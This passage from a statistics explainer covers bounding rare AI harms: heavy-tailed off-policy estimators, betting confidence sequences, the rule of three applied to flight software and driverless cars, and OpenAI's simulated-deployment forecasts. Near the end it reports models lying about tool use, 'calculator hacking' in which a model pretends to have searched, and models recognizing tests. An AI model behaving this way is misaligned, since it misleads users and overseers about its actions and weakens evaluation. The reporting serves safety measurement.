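Implicit exploration and logarithmic smoothing come with guarantees for rewards between 0 and 1. Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, allow rewards without a maximum. Their estimate is

(1/λ) · ln(average of exp(λWR)),

this time with a negative λ. A huge weighted reward makes its exponential practically 0, so it has almost no further effect on the average.

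The theory requires a moment bound rather than a known range. The average of (WR)^(1+ε) must be at most ν for some ε between 0 and 1. The loss from choosing the policy with the highest estimate then shrinks in proportion to n^(−ε/(1+ε)), the same rate as for the heavy-tailed means discussed earlier.

Behnamnia and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a Pareto distribution that has a tail index of 1.5 and a mean of 1. They drew 10,000 samples at each sample size. With 10,000 observations per sample, the ordinary average had a mean squared error of 0.84, while the new estimator, with λ = −0.1, had an error of only 0.05. But the new estimates averaged about 0.84 instead of 1, and this shortfall was no smaller than with 10 observations. It disappears only if λ moves toward 0 as the sample grows.

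An estimator that is reliably 16% too low may be fine for comparing advertisements, but it is dangerous for estimating losses because it understates them. The main guarantees bound regret and estimation error in terms that depend on ν. They don't provide a lower bound on reward or an upper bound on harm from the data alone.

When the analyst weights harm directly, all three estimators also give 0 for a log without harm, just as ordinary weighting does.

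### What no estimator can beat

No valid method can do much better than the 50.2% in the table for the assistant that deletes half the time, for the same reason that no valid rule could give the harmless system A a low bound. About 90% of logs contain no deletion and would be identical if deletions were harmless, so a valid 95% bound must be at least 50% in most of them.

*Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting* (Metelli, Russo and Restelli, 2025) turns a similar argument into a general limit. Let M be the largest absolute value of the outcome and I the average squared weight. For every estimator, there are cases in which the error is at least

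M · √(I · ln(1/δ) / (6n))

with probability at least δ. The theorem covers values of δ below 1/4 and policies different enough for I to be at least 3. (The log must also be long enough for the formula to give less than M, because an estimate of 0 is never off by more than that.) If the average squared weight is infinite but the average of W^α is finite for some α between 1 and 2, the error shrinks even more slowly, in proportion to n^(−(α−1)/α).

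As in the proof by Devroye and colleagues, two cases differ only in the value of a rare outcome, which is M in one and −M in the other. With probability 2δ, this outcome is absent from the log. The log is then the same in both cases, so any estimate must be wrong in at least one of them by at least M times the target policy's probability of that outcome.

For the assistant that deletes half the time, the average squared weight I is about 2,500. With fewer than about 125,000 decisions, no estimator can guarantee an error below 10 percentage points with 95% confidence for all problems with that value of I. This limit covers errors in either direction, so it applies to estimates of both reward and harm.

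Metelli and colleagues also show that ordinary and self-normalized weighting fall short of this limit. In the worst case, their errors grow in proportion to √(1/δ) instead of √(ln(1/δ)). If the evaluator accepts a one-in-a-million chance of failure (δ = 10⁻⁶), the error is about 270 times as large, ignoring constants. Self-normalization keeps the estimate between 0 and 1, but this doesn't remove the problem once the log is long enough for the estimate to be useful.

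Their own estimator, in its simplest form, replaces each weight W with

W / (1 − λ + λW),

where λ lies between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 stays the same, so there is no bias if the two policies are identical, and no weight can exceed 1/λ. With the best λ, the error in either direction is at most about 3.3M · √(I · ln(1/δ)/n), which matches the theoretical limit except for the constant. In a test with 1,000 draws from a normal distribution and an outcome between −100 and 100, the average error was 3.5, compared with 5.1 for self-normalization and 5.8 for ordinary weighting.

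This guarantee can put an upper bound on harm without counting safe outcomes, but the analyst has to know the average squared weight or an upper bound on it. For the assistant that deletes half the time, a margin of 10 percentage points would take about 8 million logged decisions. Metelli and colleagues also propose choosing λ from the data. This method's average error in the same test was only 2.1, but its guarantee requires a finite average cubed weight and a minimum log size that depends on the unknown averages.

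## Monitoring with infinite-variance weights: martingale and betting bounds

A developer who logs decisions every day will probably recompute the bound every day and stop as soon as it looks good enough. A bound designed to be computed only once loses its guarantee when used this way. The weights can also easily have infinite variance when actions are numbers, such as drug doses. If both policies draw the dose from normal distributions with the same center, the average squared weight is infinite when the target policy's standard deviation is at least 1.42 times the behavior policy's. Betting bounds can remain valid under both repeated checking and infinite variance, but an upper bound on harm still requires a known maximum for the harm or a moment bound.

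### Why repeated looks break an ordinary bound

Each time a 95% bound is recomputed on new data, it has another chance to be wrong. In *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation*, Hongjian Wang and Aaditya Ramdas simulated this with a heavy-tailed distribution that has finite variance. In each run, they drew 800 observations and tracked Catoni's 95% interval as the data came in. The share of runs in which the interval had missed the true mean at least once soon passed 5%. If monitoring continued forever, the interval would miss the mean at least once in every run.

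A confidence sequence is a series of bounds that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the analyst can check it after every observation, stop at any time, or extend an inconclusive test. A crude way to build one is to divide the error probability δ, here 5%, among the checks, giving half to the first, a sixth to the second, and so on. In one simulation, this method needed 880 observations to show that a mean was above 0, while Wang and Ramdas's sequence needed 246.

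### Fair games and Ville's inequality

Better confidence sequences come from martingales. A martingale is the wealth of a bettor in a fair game, where the average wealth after the next round equals the present wealth, whatever has happened so far. In 1939 Jean Ville proved that if the bettor can never go into debt, the probability of ever reaching 1/δ times the starting wealth is at most δ, however long the game lasts. For example, a bettor who starts with $1 has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching $20.

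To see why, suppose everyone who reaches $20 stops playing. The game is fair, so the average wealth of all bettors stays at $1. If more than 5% of them had stopped with $20 or more, their wealth alone would bring the average above $1, because nobody can have negative wealth to offset it. This is Markov's inequality again, extended to all times at once.

The ban on debt is essential because a bettor with unlimited credit could double the stake after every lost coin toss until winning, and would be certain to reach $20.

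### A betting bound in four rounds

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) sets up a separate game for each candidate mean m. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. In each round the wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(X − m),

where X is the next observation and λ is a stake that the bettor chooses before seeing X. If m is the true mean, X − m averages 0 and the game is fair, so the wealth reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The analyst rejects m when that happens. The candidates that remain form a confidence set, which is valid after every round.

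*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) applied this idea to importance-weighted data. Each decision by the first version of the server agent has a weight of 0.44 if the agent asked for approval and 6 if it acted alone. The developer wants a lower bound on the new version's safe rate, so X is the weight if the decision was safe and 0 if it was harmful. The table shows a test of a 50% safe rate with λ = 1, for a log of four safe decisions.

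| Round | Decision | X | 1 + (X − 0.5) | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 2 | Acts alone | 6 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| 3 | Asks | 0.44 | 0.94 | 5.8 |
| 4 | Acts alone | 6 | 6.5 | 37.7 |

The wealth has passed 20, so the developer can reject a safe rate of 50% with 95% confidence. Repeating the calculation for other candidate rates rules out all safe rates below 73%, which puts the harm rate at 27% or less (the true rate is 6.4%). This log was lucky, because two solo decisions in four happen only about 5% of the time. If the last decision had been harmful, the wealth would have fallen to 2.9.

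The bound is valid under any rule for choosing λ that uses only earlier observations. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026) describes the bet as the method's only free design choice. The bet determines how quickly the analyst can reject false candidates. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, recommend a bet that shrinks as the number of rounds and the observed variance grow. In their simulations, betting bounds were tighter than closed-form bounds, which replace the product with a simpler, smaller expression. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses betting sequences with importance weights to test claims about the internal workings of AI models.

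### Why the upper bound needs a ceiling

The bettor in the table does worst when X is 0, which multiplies the wealth by 1 − λm. This factor is never negative if λ is at most 1/m, so the wealth can't become negative, however large X is. The lower bound therefore needs neither a maximum weight nor a finite variance.

A direct upper bound requires the opposite bet, that the mean is below m. The factor is then 1 + λ(m − X), where λ is the stake, and a large X can make it negative. With m = 1 and λ = 0.01, an X of 600 gives −4.99, so the bettor owes about five times the wealth they had. Ville's inequality requires nonnegative wealth, so it no longer applies. If X can't exceed a ceiling b, wealth stays nonnegative for any stake up to 1/(b − m). Without a ceiling, only a stake of 0 guarantees this, and the wealth then never changes.

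Suppose losses are capped at b and every observed loss is 0. At the largest safe stake, each round multiplies the bettor's wealth by b/(b − m), and after n rounds the bettor has rejected every mean m above about 3b/n. This is the zero-failure bound times the largest possible loss, and it now holds at every look. But a single loss of size b would reduce the bettor's wealth to zero. At half the stake, the bettor would keep half the wealth after such a loss, but the bound after n zeros would be about 6b/n.

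Choosing a different bet does not remove the need for an upper bound on the observations. Clerico (2024), in *Optimal e-value testing for properly constrained hypotheses*, studies all bets that an analyst can place on one observation at a time. For every valid bet on the mean, there is one of the form 1 + λ(X − m) whose payoff is at least as large at every X and never negative. If observations can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only λ = 0 keeps the payoff from going negative, which is Bahadur and Savage's theorem stated in terms of betting.

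If the harm has a known maximum, counting safe outcomes avoids the problem, as in the table. Waudby-Smith and colleagues call this the "mirroring trick".

### Pareto weights with infinite variance

Mineiro (2022), in *A lower confidence sequence for the changing mean*, compared this kind of bound with an empirical Bernstein confidence sequence, a version of the fixed-sample bound that permits repeated looks. In the simulation, the weights followed a Pareto distribution with infinite variance and the rewards lay between 0 and 1. After about 100,000 examples, a very large weight "completely reset" the empirical Bernstein sequence, which remained valid but lost all the precision it had gained. Mineiro's sequence continued to converge. If the simulation ran forever, the empirical Bernstein sequence would reset infinitely many times.

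The two formulas treat large values very differently. Before each round, Mineiro's bettor makes a prediction X̂ between 0 and 1, and bets on how far X will exceed it. For a fixed stake λ, the lower bound on the mean after n rounds is

average of X̂ + [sum of ln(1 + λ(X − X̂)) − ln(1/δ)] / (λn).

The empirical Bernstein sequence replaces each logarithm with the smaller quantity λY − ψ(λ)Y², where Y = X − X̂ and ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ. This makes little difference when Y is small. But suppose X is 100,000 at round 100,000. This observation adds 1 to the sample mean, but its square makes the empirical Bernstein margin at least 2.4 for any stake. Because the true mean can't exceed 1, the other observations usually add too little to the sample mean to make up the difference, and the lower bound falls below 0. In Mineiro's formula with λ = 0.1, the same observation raises the bound by about 0.0009.

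Mineiro proves that, with the same stake and predictions, the new bettor always has at least as much wealth as the empirical Bernstein one. The full method spreads the initial wealth over many stakes because no single stake λ suits every sample size. If the mean of X^q is finite for some q between 1 and 2, the gap between the bound and the sample's information shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−(q−1)/q), and the analyst doesn't need to know q. This is consistent with the 1956 theorem because rewards between 0 and 1 still have a mean of at most 1 after weighting.

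A second simulation was closer to ordinary business use, with 20 actions and a behavior policy that explored 10% of the time. The average squared weight was only 10, but the largest weight, which came after about 100 examples, visibly lowered the empirical Bernstein bound. It did not affect Mineiro's bound, which takes longer to compute but took only about 20 milliseconds for a million observations on a laptop.

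Mineiro obtained upper bounds by the same mirroring, so an upper bound on a harm rate is still possible when the weights have infinite variance, though it converges more slowly.

### Systems that change during the evaluation

The betting game is fair if the next observation has expected value m given everything before it, so the observations don't have to be independent or come from the same distribution. Waudby-Smith and colleagues therefore let the behavior policy learn while the evaluation is running, as in a clinical trial that gradually moves patients to the better treatment.

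The behavior policy must still give some probability to every action the target policy might take. This excludes algorithms that always choose the option with the highest upper confidence bound, because past data fully determine their next choice. Waudby-Smith and colleagues also assume that earlier actions don't affect later situations. If a server agent breaks something on Monday and deals with the consequences on Tuesday, the bound no longer describes what would have happened if the new version had been running from the start.

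They also add predictions of the reward to reduce the variance, as doubly robust estimators do. An unrestricted prediction could make X very negative and ruin the bettor, so they limit it so that X stays above −k, for a chosen k. The largest safe stake is then 1/(m + k) instead of 1/m. A larger k makes the bounds wider at first but can make them narrower later if the predictions are good.

When the true mean changes over time, an ordinary betting bound covers a weighted average of the past means, with weights that depend on the data. Mineiro's bound covers their plain average, which is easier to interpret but can still hide a recent problem. If a system's harm rate is 1% for the first 90% of its decisions and then jumps to 10%, the running average at the end is 1.9%. A developer who wants to detect such a jump needs a separate bound for recent decisions.

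### Moment bounds as insurance

For losses with no known maximum, the analyst needs a moment bound, which works like insurance against the bettor's ruin. Wang and Ramdas use Catoni's influence function for this. If the variance is at most σ², a bet that the mean is below m multiplies the wealth by

exp(−φ(λ(X − m)) − λ²σ²/2),

where φ(x) is ln(1 + x + x²/2) for positive x and −ln(1 − x + x²/2) for negative x. Take m = 1 and λ = 0.01 again, with σ = 10. An X of 600 now divides the wealth by 25 instead of putting the bettor into debt. The term λ²σ²/2 is the insurance premium, and it costs about half a percent of the wealth per round. An X of 0 therefore raises the wealth by 0.5% instead of 1%, and rejecting a mean of 1 takes about 600 zeros in a row.

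The method also works with infinite variance if the squares are replaced by p-th powers, with p between 1 and 2, and the analyst supplies an upper bound v on the average p-th power of the distance from the mean. Wang and Ramdas demonstrate this on Pareto data with a tail index of 1.8, using p = 1.5 and v = 5. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the interval's width shrinks at the same rate as that of an interval computed only once. *Catoni-style Confidence Sequences under Infinite Variance* (2022) develops similar sequences.

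Clerico shows that these are not the best possible bets under a moment bound. If the average of X² is at most 1, the best ones have the form

1 + λ(X − m) + β(X² − 1),

where β is not negative. With m = 0.5, λ = −0.5 and β = 0.06, the bettor is betting on a low mean. An X of 0 multiplies the wealth by 1.19 and an X of 4 multiplies it by 0.15, as one would expect. But an X of 10 multiplies it by 2.19, because such a large value is evidence against the assumed ceiling.

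This game tests the mean and the ceiling together. If the ceiling is wrong, a series of huge losses could lower the upper bound on the average loss, which would be dangerous in a safety monitor. The analyst can guard against this by also placing the opposite bets. Huge values then count against every candidate mean, and the confidence set eventually becomes empty, which shows that an assumption is wrong.

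### Closed formulas from 2025 and 2026

Chugg and Ramdas's empirical Bernstein sequence of December 2025 requires observations between 0 and 1. It has a closed formula, is centered on the ordinary sample mean and allows the true mean to change. In their experiments it was the tightest such sequence for samples of up to about a million, although the best earlier formula for a constant mean was tighter up to roughly 500 to 1,000 observations. To use the new sequence with infinite-variance weights, an analyst would first have to truncate the weighted outcomes at a threshold. If the threshold stays fixed, the lower bound leaves out the part of the mean that truncation removes, however long the log.

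The newer *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada, 2026) covers unbounded data, but requires an upper bound on the average of some power above 2 of the distance from the mean. It proves that a loose bound adds almost nothing to the interval's width when the sample is large. For independent data from one distribution, the 95% interval for a single look approaches the textbook 1.96σ/√n on either side, and the analyst doesn't need to know the true σ. The margin of the confidence sequence, which allows unlimited looks, approaches σ · √(2 ln(ln n) / n), the narrowest possible. At a million observations that formula gives about 2.3σ/√n, so in theory unlimited looks widen the interval only slightly.

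At realistic sample sizes, the gain depends on how loose the assumption is. In one set of simulations, Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada assumed only that the tails were no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. With 1,000 observations, their 95% interval was 36% narrower than the usual one based on the same assumption when the true standard deviation was 0.25, but 18% wider when it was 1. With a true standard deviation of 0.5, their confidence sequence was about half as wide as a standard one after 10,000 observations.

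These results don't extend to infinite variance. *Moment-Orthogonal Quadratic-Envelope E-Processes for Anytime-Valid Location Inference* (2026) gives narrower confidence sequences for unbounded data, but it requires the variance and the third and fourth central moments, none of which it estimates from the data being tested. Monitoring the variance can't supply the missing upper bound either. *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2026) gives confidence sequences for the variance, but only for observations with a known range.

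### Waiting for rare actions

A confidence sequence lets the developer stop at the right time, but it can't make up for data missing from the log so that they can stop sooner. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) makes this point about forecasts of extreme outcomes. The number of times an outcome exceeds the forecast acts as the sample size, regardless of how many rounds the analyst observes.

The same is true of rare actions. The database assistant deletes records half the time, but the behavior policy deletes only once in 10,000 decisions. Until the log contains a deletion, the upper bound on harm stays at 50% or more, however often the developer checks it. If deletions are in fact harmless, so that the true harm rate is 0, the developer still needs roughly 1.3 million logged decisions, including about 130 deletions, to show that the harm rate is below 10%, even with the best constant stake.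 About 30 direct tests of the new version without a failure would show the same.

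## Testing without a failure: flight software, driven miles and chatbot conversations

An evaluator who can run the new system directly, as in the 30 tests of the database assistant, doesn't need importance weights. Each test ends in a pass or a failure, so no observation can exceed 1. The upper bound on harm may still be too weak, because confirming a very low failure rate takes more tests than anyone can run.

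### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. It passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound after n passes is the failure rate at which this probability is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

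The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the idea to samples with failures. After k failures, the upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%:

Σ C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n−j) = 0.05, summed over j from 0 to k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n tests fail. When failures are rare, the bound is about 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three.

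| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failure | With one failure | With three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 7,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 78,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 780,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 7.8 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 7.8 billion |

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which splits the error probability between a lower and an upper bound. At 95% confidence, this raises the upper bound after n passes to 3.7/n. The paper applies it to a model's answers to a single prompt, so the interval covers the randomness in those answers but not the variety of users' requests.

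No inequality can improve on the zero-failure bound, for the same reason that no valid rule could give a low bound on average loss after 1,000 zeros. A system with a failure rate of 0.25% passes 1,000 tests in a row about 8% of the time. If a rule gave a bound of 0.2% after 1,000 passes, instead of 0.3%, it would be wrong in all of those cases, which is more than the 5% a valid 95% rule allows. By the same argument, no valid rule can improve on the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, provided that the rule never gives a lower bound for more failures.

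A system that meets the limit can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it completes the required number of tests without a failure only 22% of the time. It has a 95% chance of passing only if its failure rate is about 58 times lower than the limit.

If a developer responds to a single failure by testing until the total reaches the figure in the next column, the chance of wrongly approving the system rises. Suppose the true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000. The system has a 5% chance of passing the first 3,000 tests, and a further 2.6% chance of failing one of them and then passing the next 1,700 or so. The total chance of wrongly approving it is therefore 7.6%. To avoid this increase, the developer must fix the number of tests in advance or use a confidence sequence.

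The formula also relies on assumptions about the tests. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) lists several: the tests must be independent and resemble actual use, the system must stay the same, and the judge must recognize failures. If the judge misses one failure in five, the upper bound after n apparent passes rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. Dependence between tests can raise it more. Suppose an evaluator draws 100 prompts at random and collects 10 answers to each, and the model either always or never fails on a given prompt. The 1,000 answers then count as only 100 independent tests, and the upper bound is 3% instead of 0.3%.

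### One failure in a billion hours

The most often quoted reliability requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this is less extreme than it sounds. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a 30-year lifetime, it leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The official figure excluded software faults, but they consider it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers quantify other risks.

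Showing this failure rate with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy of the system. The whole fleet flies only about 100 million hours over its service life. If no failure occurred in all that time, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be 30 times the target.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour flight. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of 1.1 million years to appear when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, add that such systems are rarely cheap enough to test more than 10 copies.

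Testers normally fix the bugs they find, and Butler and Finelli tried to predict the final failure rate from the rate of improvement. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08%, by a factor of about 4 per fix on average. If this trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the corresponding times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

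Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns diminish because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later fixes remove rarer and rarer ones. In their example of a command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times the estimate. A fix can also introduce a new bug, so strictly speaking the count of passes should start again from zero after every fix.

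Engineers can also borrow an idea from hardware, where they combine several unreliable parts into a reliable system. Three teams could write separate programs from the same specification, and the system could use the majority output. Suppose each program fails on one execution in a million. If their failures are independent, two programs fail together only about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution per second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If the failures aren't independent, the failure probability per hour could be anywhere from 0 to about 1%.

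Experiments don't support the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Separate teams can make similar mistakes, and some inputs are difficult for all of them.

Testing would take too long to show that shared failures are rare enough. Butler and Finelli describe programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failure, so the testers might conclude that the programs fail independently. Their estimate of the system's failure rate would then be more than 300 times too low.

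Butler and Finelli found an exception for software that is seldom used and quick to test. If a program receives one input a month but can process a test input in a tenth of a second, a program failing at the target rate would take an average of only 16 days of testing to fail. This doesn't help with flight control software, which handles ten or more inputs per second.

Littlewood and Strigini also express the limit as a prediction. An observer who starts with no opinion about the software and sees it run for t hours without a failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without one. An observer without strong prior beliefs therefore needs to see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds on another billion.

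### How many miles without a death?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organization RAND, applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

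Some deaths will probably occur, and estimating their rate takes much longer. To get an estimate within 20% of the true rate, the cars would have to drive until about 96 people had died. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing that the cars have a lower death rate than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles if their true rate were 20% lower. Google's 55 test cars had driven 1.3 million miles by then.

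The first of these distances is now within reach. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's project, reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It also reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. That works out to about 3 such crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers.

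The Clopper–Pearson upper bound for 3 crashes in 271.3 million miles is 0.029 per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21, about seven times as high. If the benchmark is accurate, sampling error can't explain the difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles that also found a lower crash rate, with 1.28 crashes of all kinds per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

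These figures don't establish that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it is unclear how many of the three crashes were fatal. The table shows the upper bound for each possible number of fatal crashes.

| Fatal crashes among the three | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

The national death rate was 1.20 per 100 million miles in 2024, so even with no fatal crashes, the data would barely show that Waymo's rate is lower. The comparison is also rough, because one crash can kill several people and the national figure includes freeways and country roads. Waymo's cars probably cause fewer deaths, since they have far fewer serious crashes, but this is inferred from how crashes cause deaths and has not yet been shown statistically.

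Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene. A low crash rate on city streets, over any number of miles, is no evidence about how safely the cars drive through freeway construction zones.

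### OpenAI's simulated deployments

Chatbots are much easier to test than aircraft or cars, because a developer can run many conversations at once and a harmful answer in a test hurts nobody. The difficulty is finding test conversations that resemble real ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI developed for this:

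1. Take a random sample of users' conversations with the previous model, after removing identifying information.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Let the new model write the next response.
4. Have another model check the responses for 20 categories of misbehavior, such as extremist content or lying about the use of tools.

The share of responses in each category is the forecast for the new model. After the release, the researchers apply the same checks to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast. Each simulation starts from a conversation with the old model and covers only one response.

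Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases: 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the results don't cover them. The forecasts were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the observed rates. When a category's rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between releases, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time.

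The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses. Williams and colleagues finalized these forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the outcomes.

| Category | Forecast | Observed | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
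| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

Of the 20 forecasts, 12 were too low, which is the more dangerous error for a safety claim. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. In categories whose rates changed substantially, the simulation came closer than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

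### What the 0.003% threshold means

Williams and colleagues also looked for kinds of misbehavior outside their 20 categories. They found none in the GPT-5.4 conversations and concluded with 95% confidence that no new kind occurred in more than 0.00286% of them, or about 1 in 35,000.

The zero-failure bound would reach this threshold with about 105,000 conversations, but Williams and colleagues used about 700,000. They needed more because they assumed their search would reliably notice a new kind of misbehavior only if it appeared at least 10 times. They also allowed for up to 10 new kinds and divided the 5% error probability among them, leaving 0.5% for each. A kind that appears 20 times on average appears fewer than 10 times in about 0.5% of samples, so the threshold is about 20/n instead of 3/n.

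The 700,000 conversations took place after the release, so OpenAI did not have the threshold as a guarantee when it decided to release the model. The threshold also depends on the search never missing anything that appears 10 times. The evidence for this is limited. The search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that is a single, fairly common behavior.

Whether 1 in 35,000 is low enough depends on the harm and the number of users. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, that rate would allow almost 3,000 cases a day of each new kind.

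### A forecast that was 21 times too low

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The previous model did this in 11 of every 100,000 responses. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2.

Sampling error can't explain this. The forecast used about 200,000 conversations with the previous model, so 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three cases. The 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound is 3.9 per 100,000, and even a bound with a one-in-a-million chance of failing would be about 11 per 100,000. If the simulated responses had a true rate of 35.2 per 100,000, the sample would have contained about 70 cases.

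The bound is correct for the simulation, but the simulation differed from actual use in two ways that could matter. The conversations came from users of the old model, and the software that generated the test responses differed from the real product's. To separate the two effects, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with GPT-5.4's own conversations as starting points. Most of the largest errors, including this one, came mainly from the software. If the software had matched the real product's perfectly, the largest remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

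More simulated conversations would have made the upper bound more misleading. With 2 million conversations and the same simulated rate, the bound would have fallen from 3.9 to about 2.3 per 100,000, further below the true rate.

A developer could multiply future bounds by a safety factor to allow for such mismatches, but would have to estimate that factor from limited data too. For GPT-5.4, 19 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of 3.6. If the categories were independent, one larger miss in 20 would give a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 22% on the share of categories with such misses. But the categories share the same software and model, so the 20 forecasts provide even less evidence than this.

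A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it flagged at least 98.9% of the conversations from each group of traditional evaluations and 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated deployments was much closer to that for real use. A thousand passes on tests that a model recognizes could therefore be poor evidence of how it behaves with users.

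Realistic simulations are harder to build when an AI agent uses tools, because the results depend on files and services outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. For coding agents inside OpenAI, Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools' responses. When this model had only limited information, a GPT-5.4-based judge mistook the simulated run for the real one in 11.6% of comparisons. When the model had access to the original conversation, the code, records of past tool calls and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that developers can make simulations much more realistic, although a simulation that the judge can't tell from a real run may still misrepresent rare failures.

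A simulation can be perfectly realistic and still not contain the rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of a million conversations would miss about 90% of the time. They suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting for this afterward.

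## Measuring rare language model failures by sampling where they are common

Oversampling the conversations that are likely to go wrong, as Williams and colleagues suggest, is a form of importance sampling. The evaluator chooses the sampling distribution instead of inheriting it from a log, as in the earlier cases, and can make harmful answers common. Two studies from 2026 estimate the failure rates of language models this way, using far fewer samples than direct testing. Their estimates mostly agree with direct tests where a comparison is possible. But a failure that is also rare under the chosen distribution usually doesn't appear in the samples, so these samples give a weaker upper bound on harm than direct testing would, unless the evaluator knows where failures can occur.

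### How 500 samples can measure a rate of 1 in 10,000

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a request once in 10,000 tries. A direct test with 500 answers has a 95% chance of producing no harmful answers, and estimating the rate to within 10% takes about a million answers by Owen's rule.

Suppose the evaluator samples from an altered model that gives the same harmful answers half the time. Each harmful answer is 5,000 times rarer under the original model, so its weight is 1/5,000. About 250 of 500 samples are harmful, and the weighted estimate of the original model's rate of harmful answers is (250 × 1/5,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Its standard error is only about 4.5% of the estimate.

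The ideal sampling distribution contains only harmful answers, each in proportion to its probability under the original model. Every weight then equals the harm rate, so a single sample would be enough to measure it. Building this distribution requires already knowing the harm rate, but evaluators can try to approximate the distribution.

### Harmful answers from five open models

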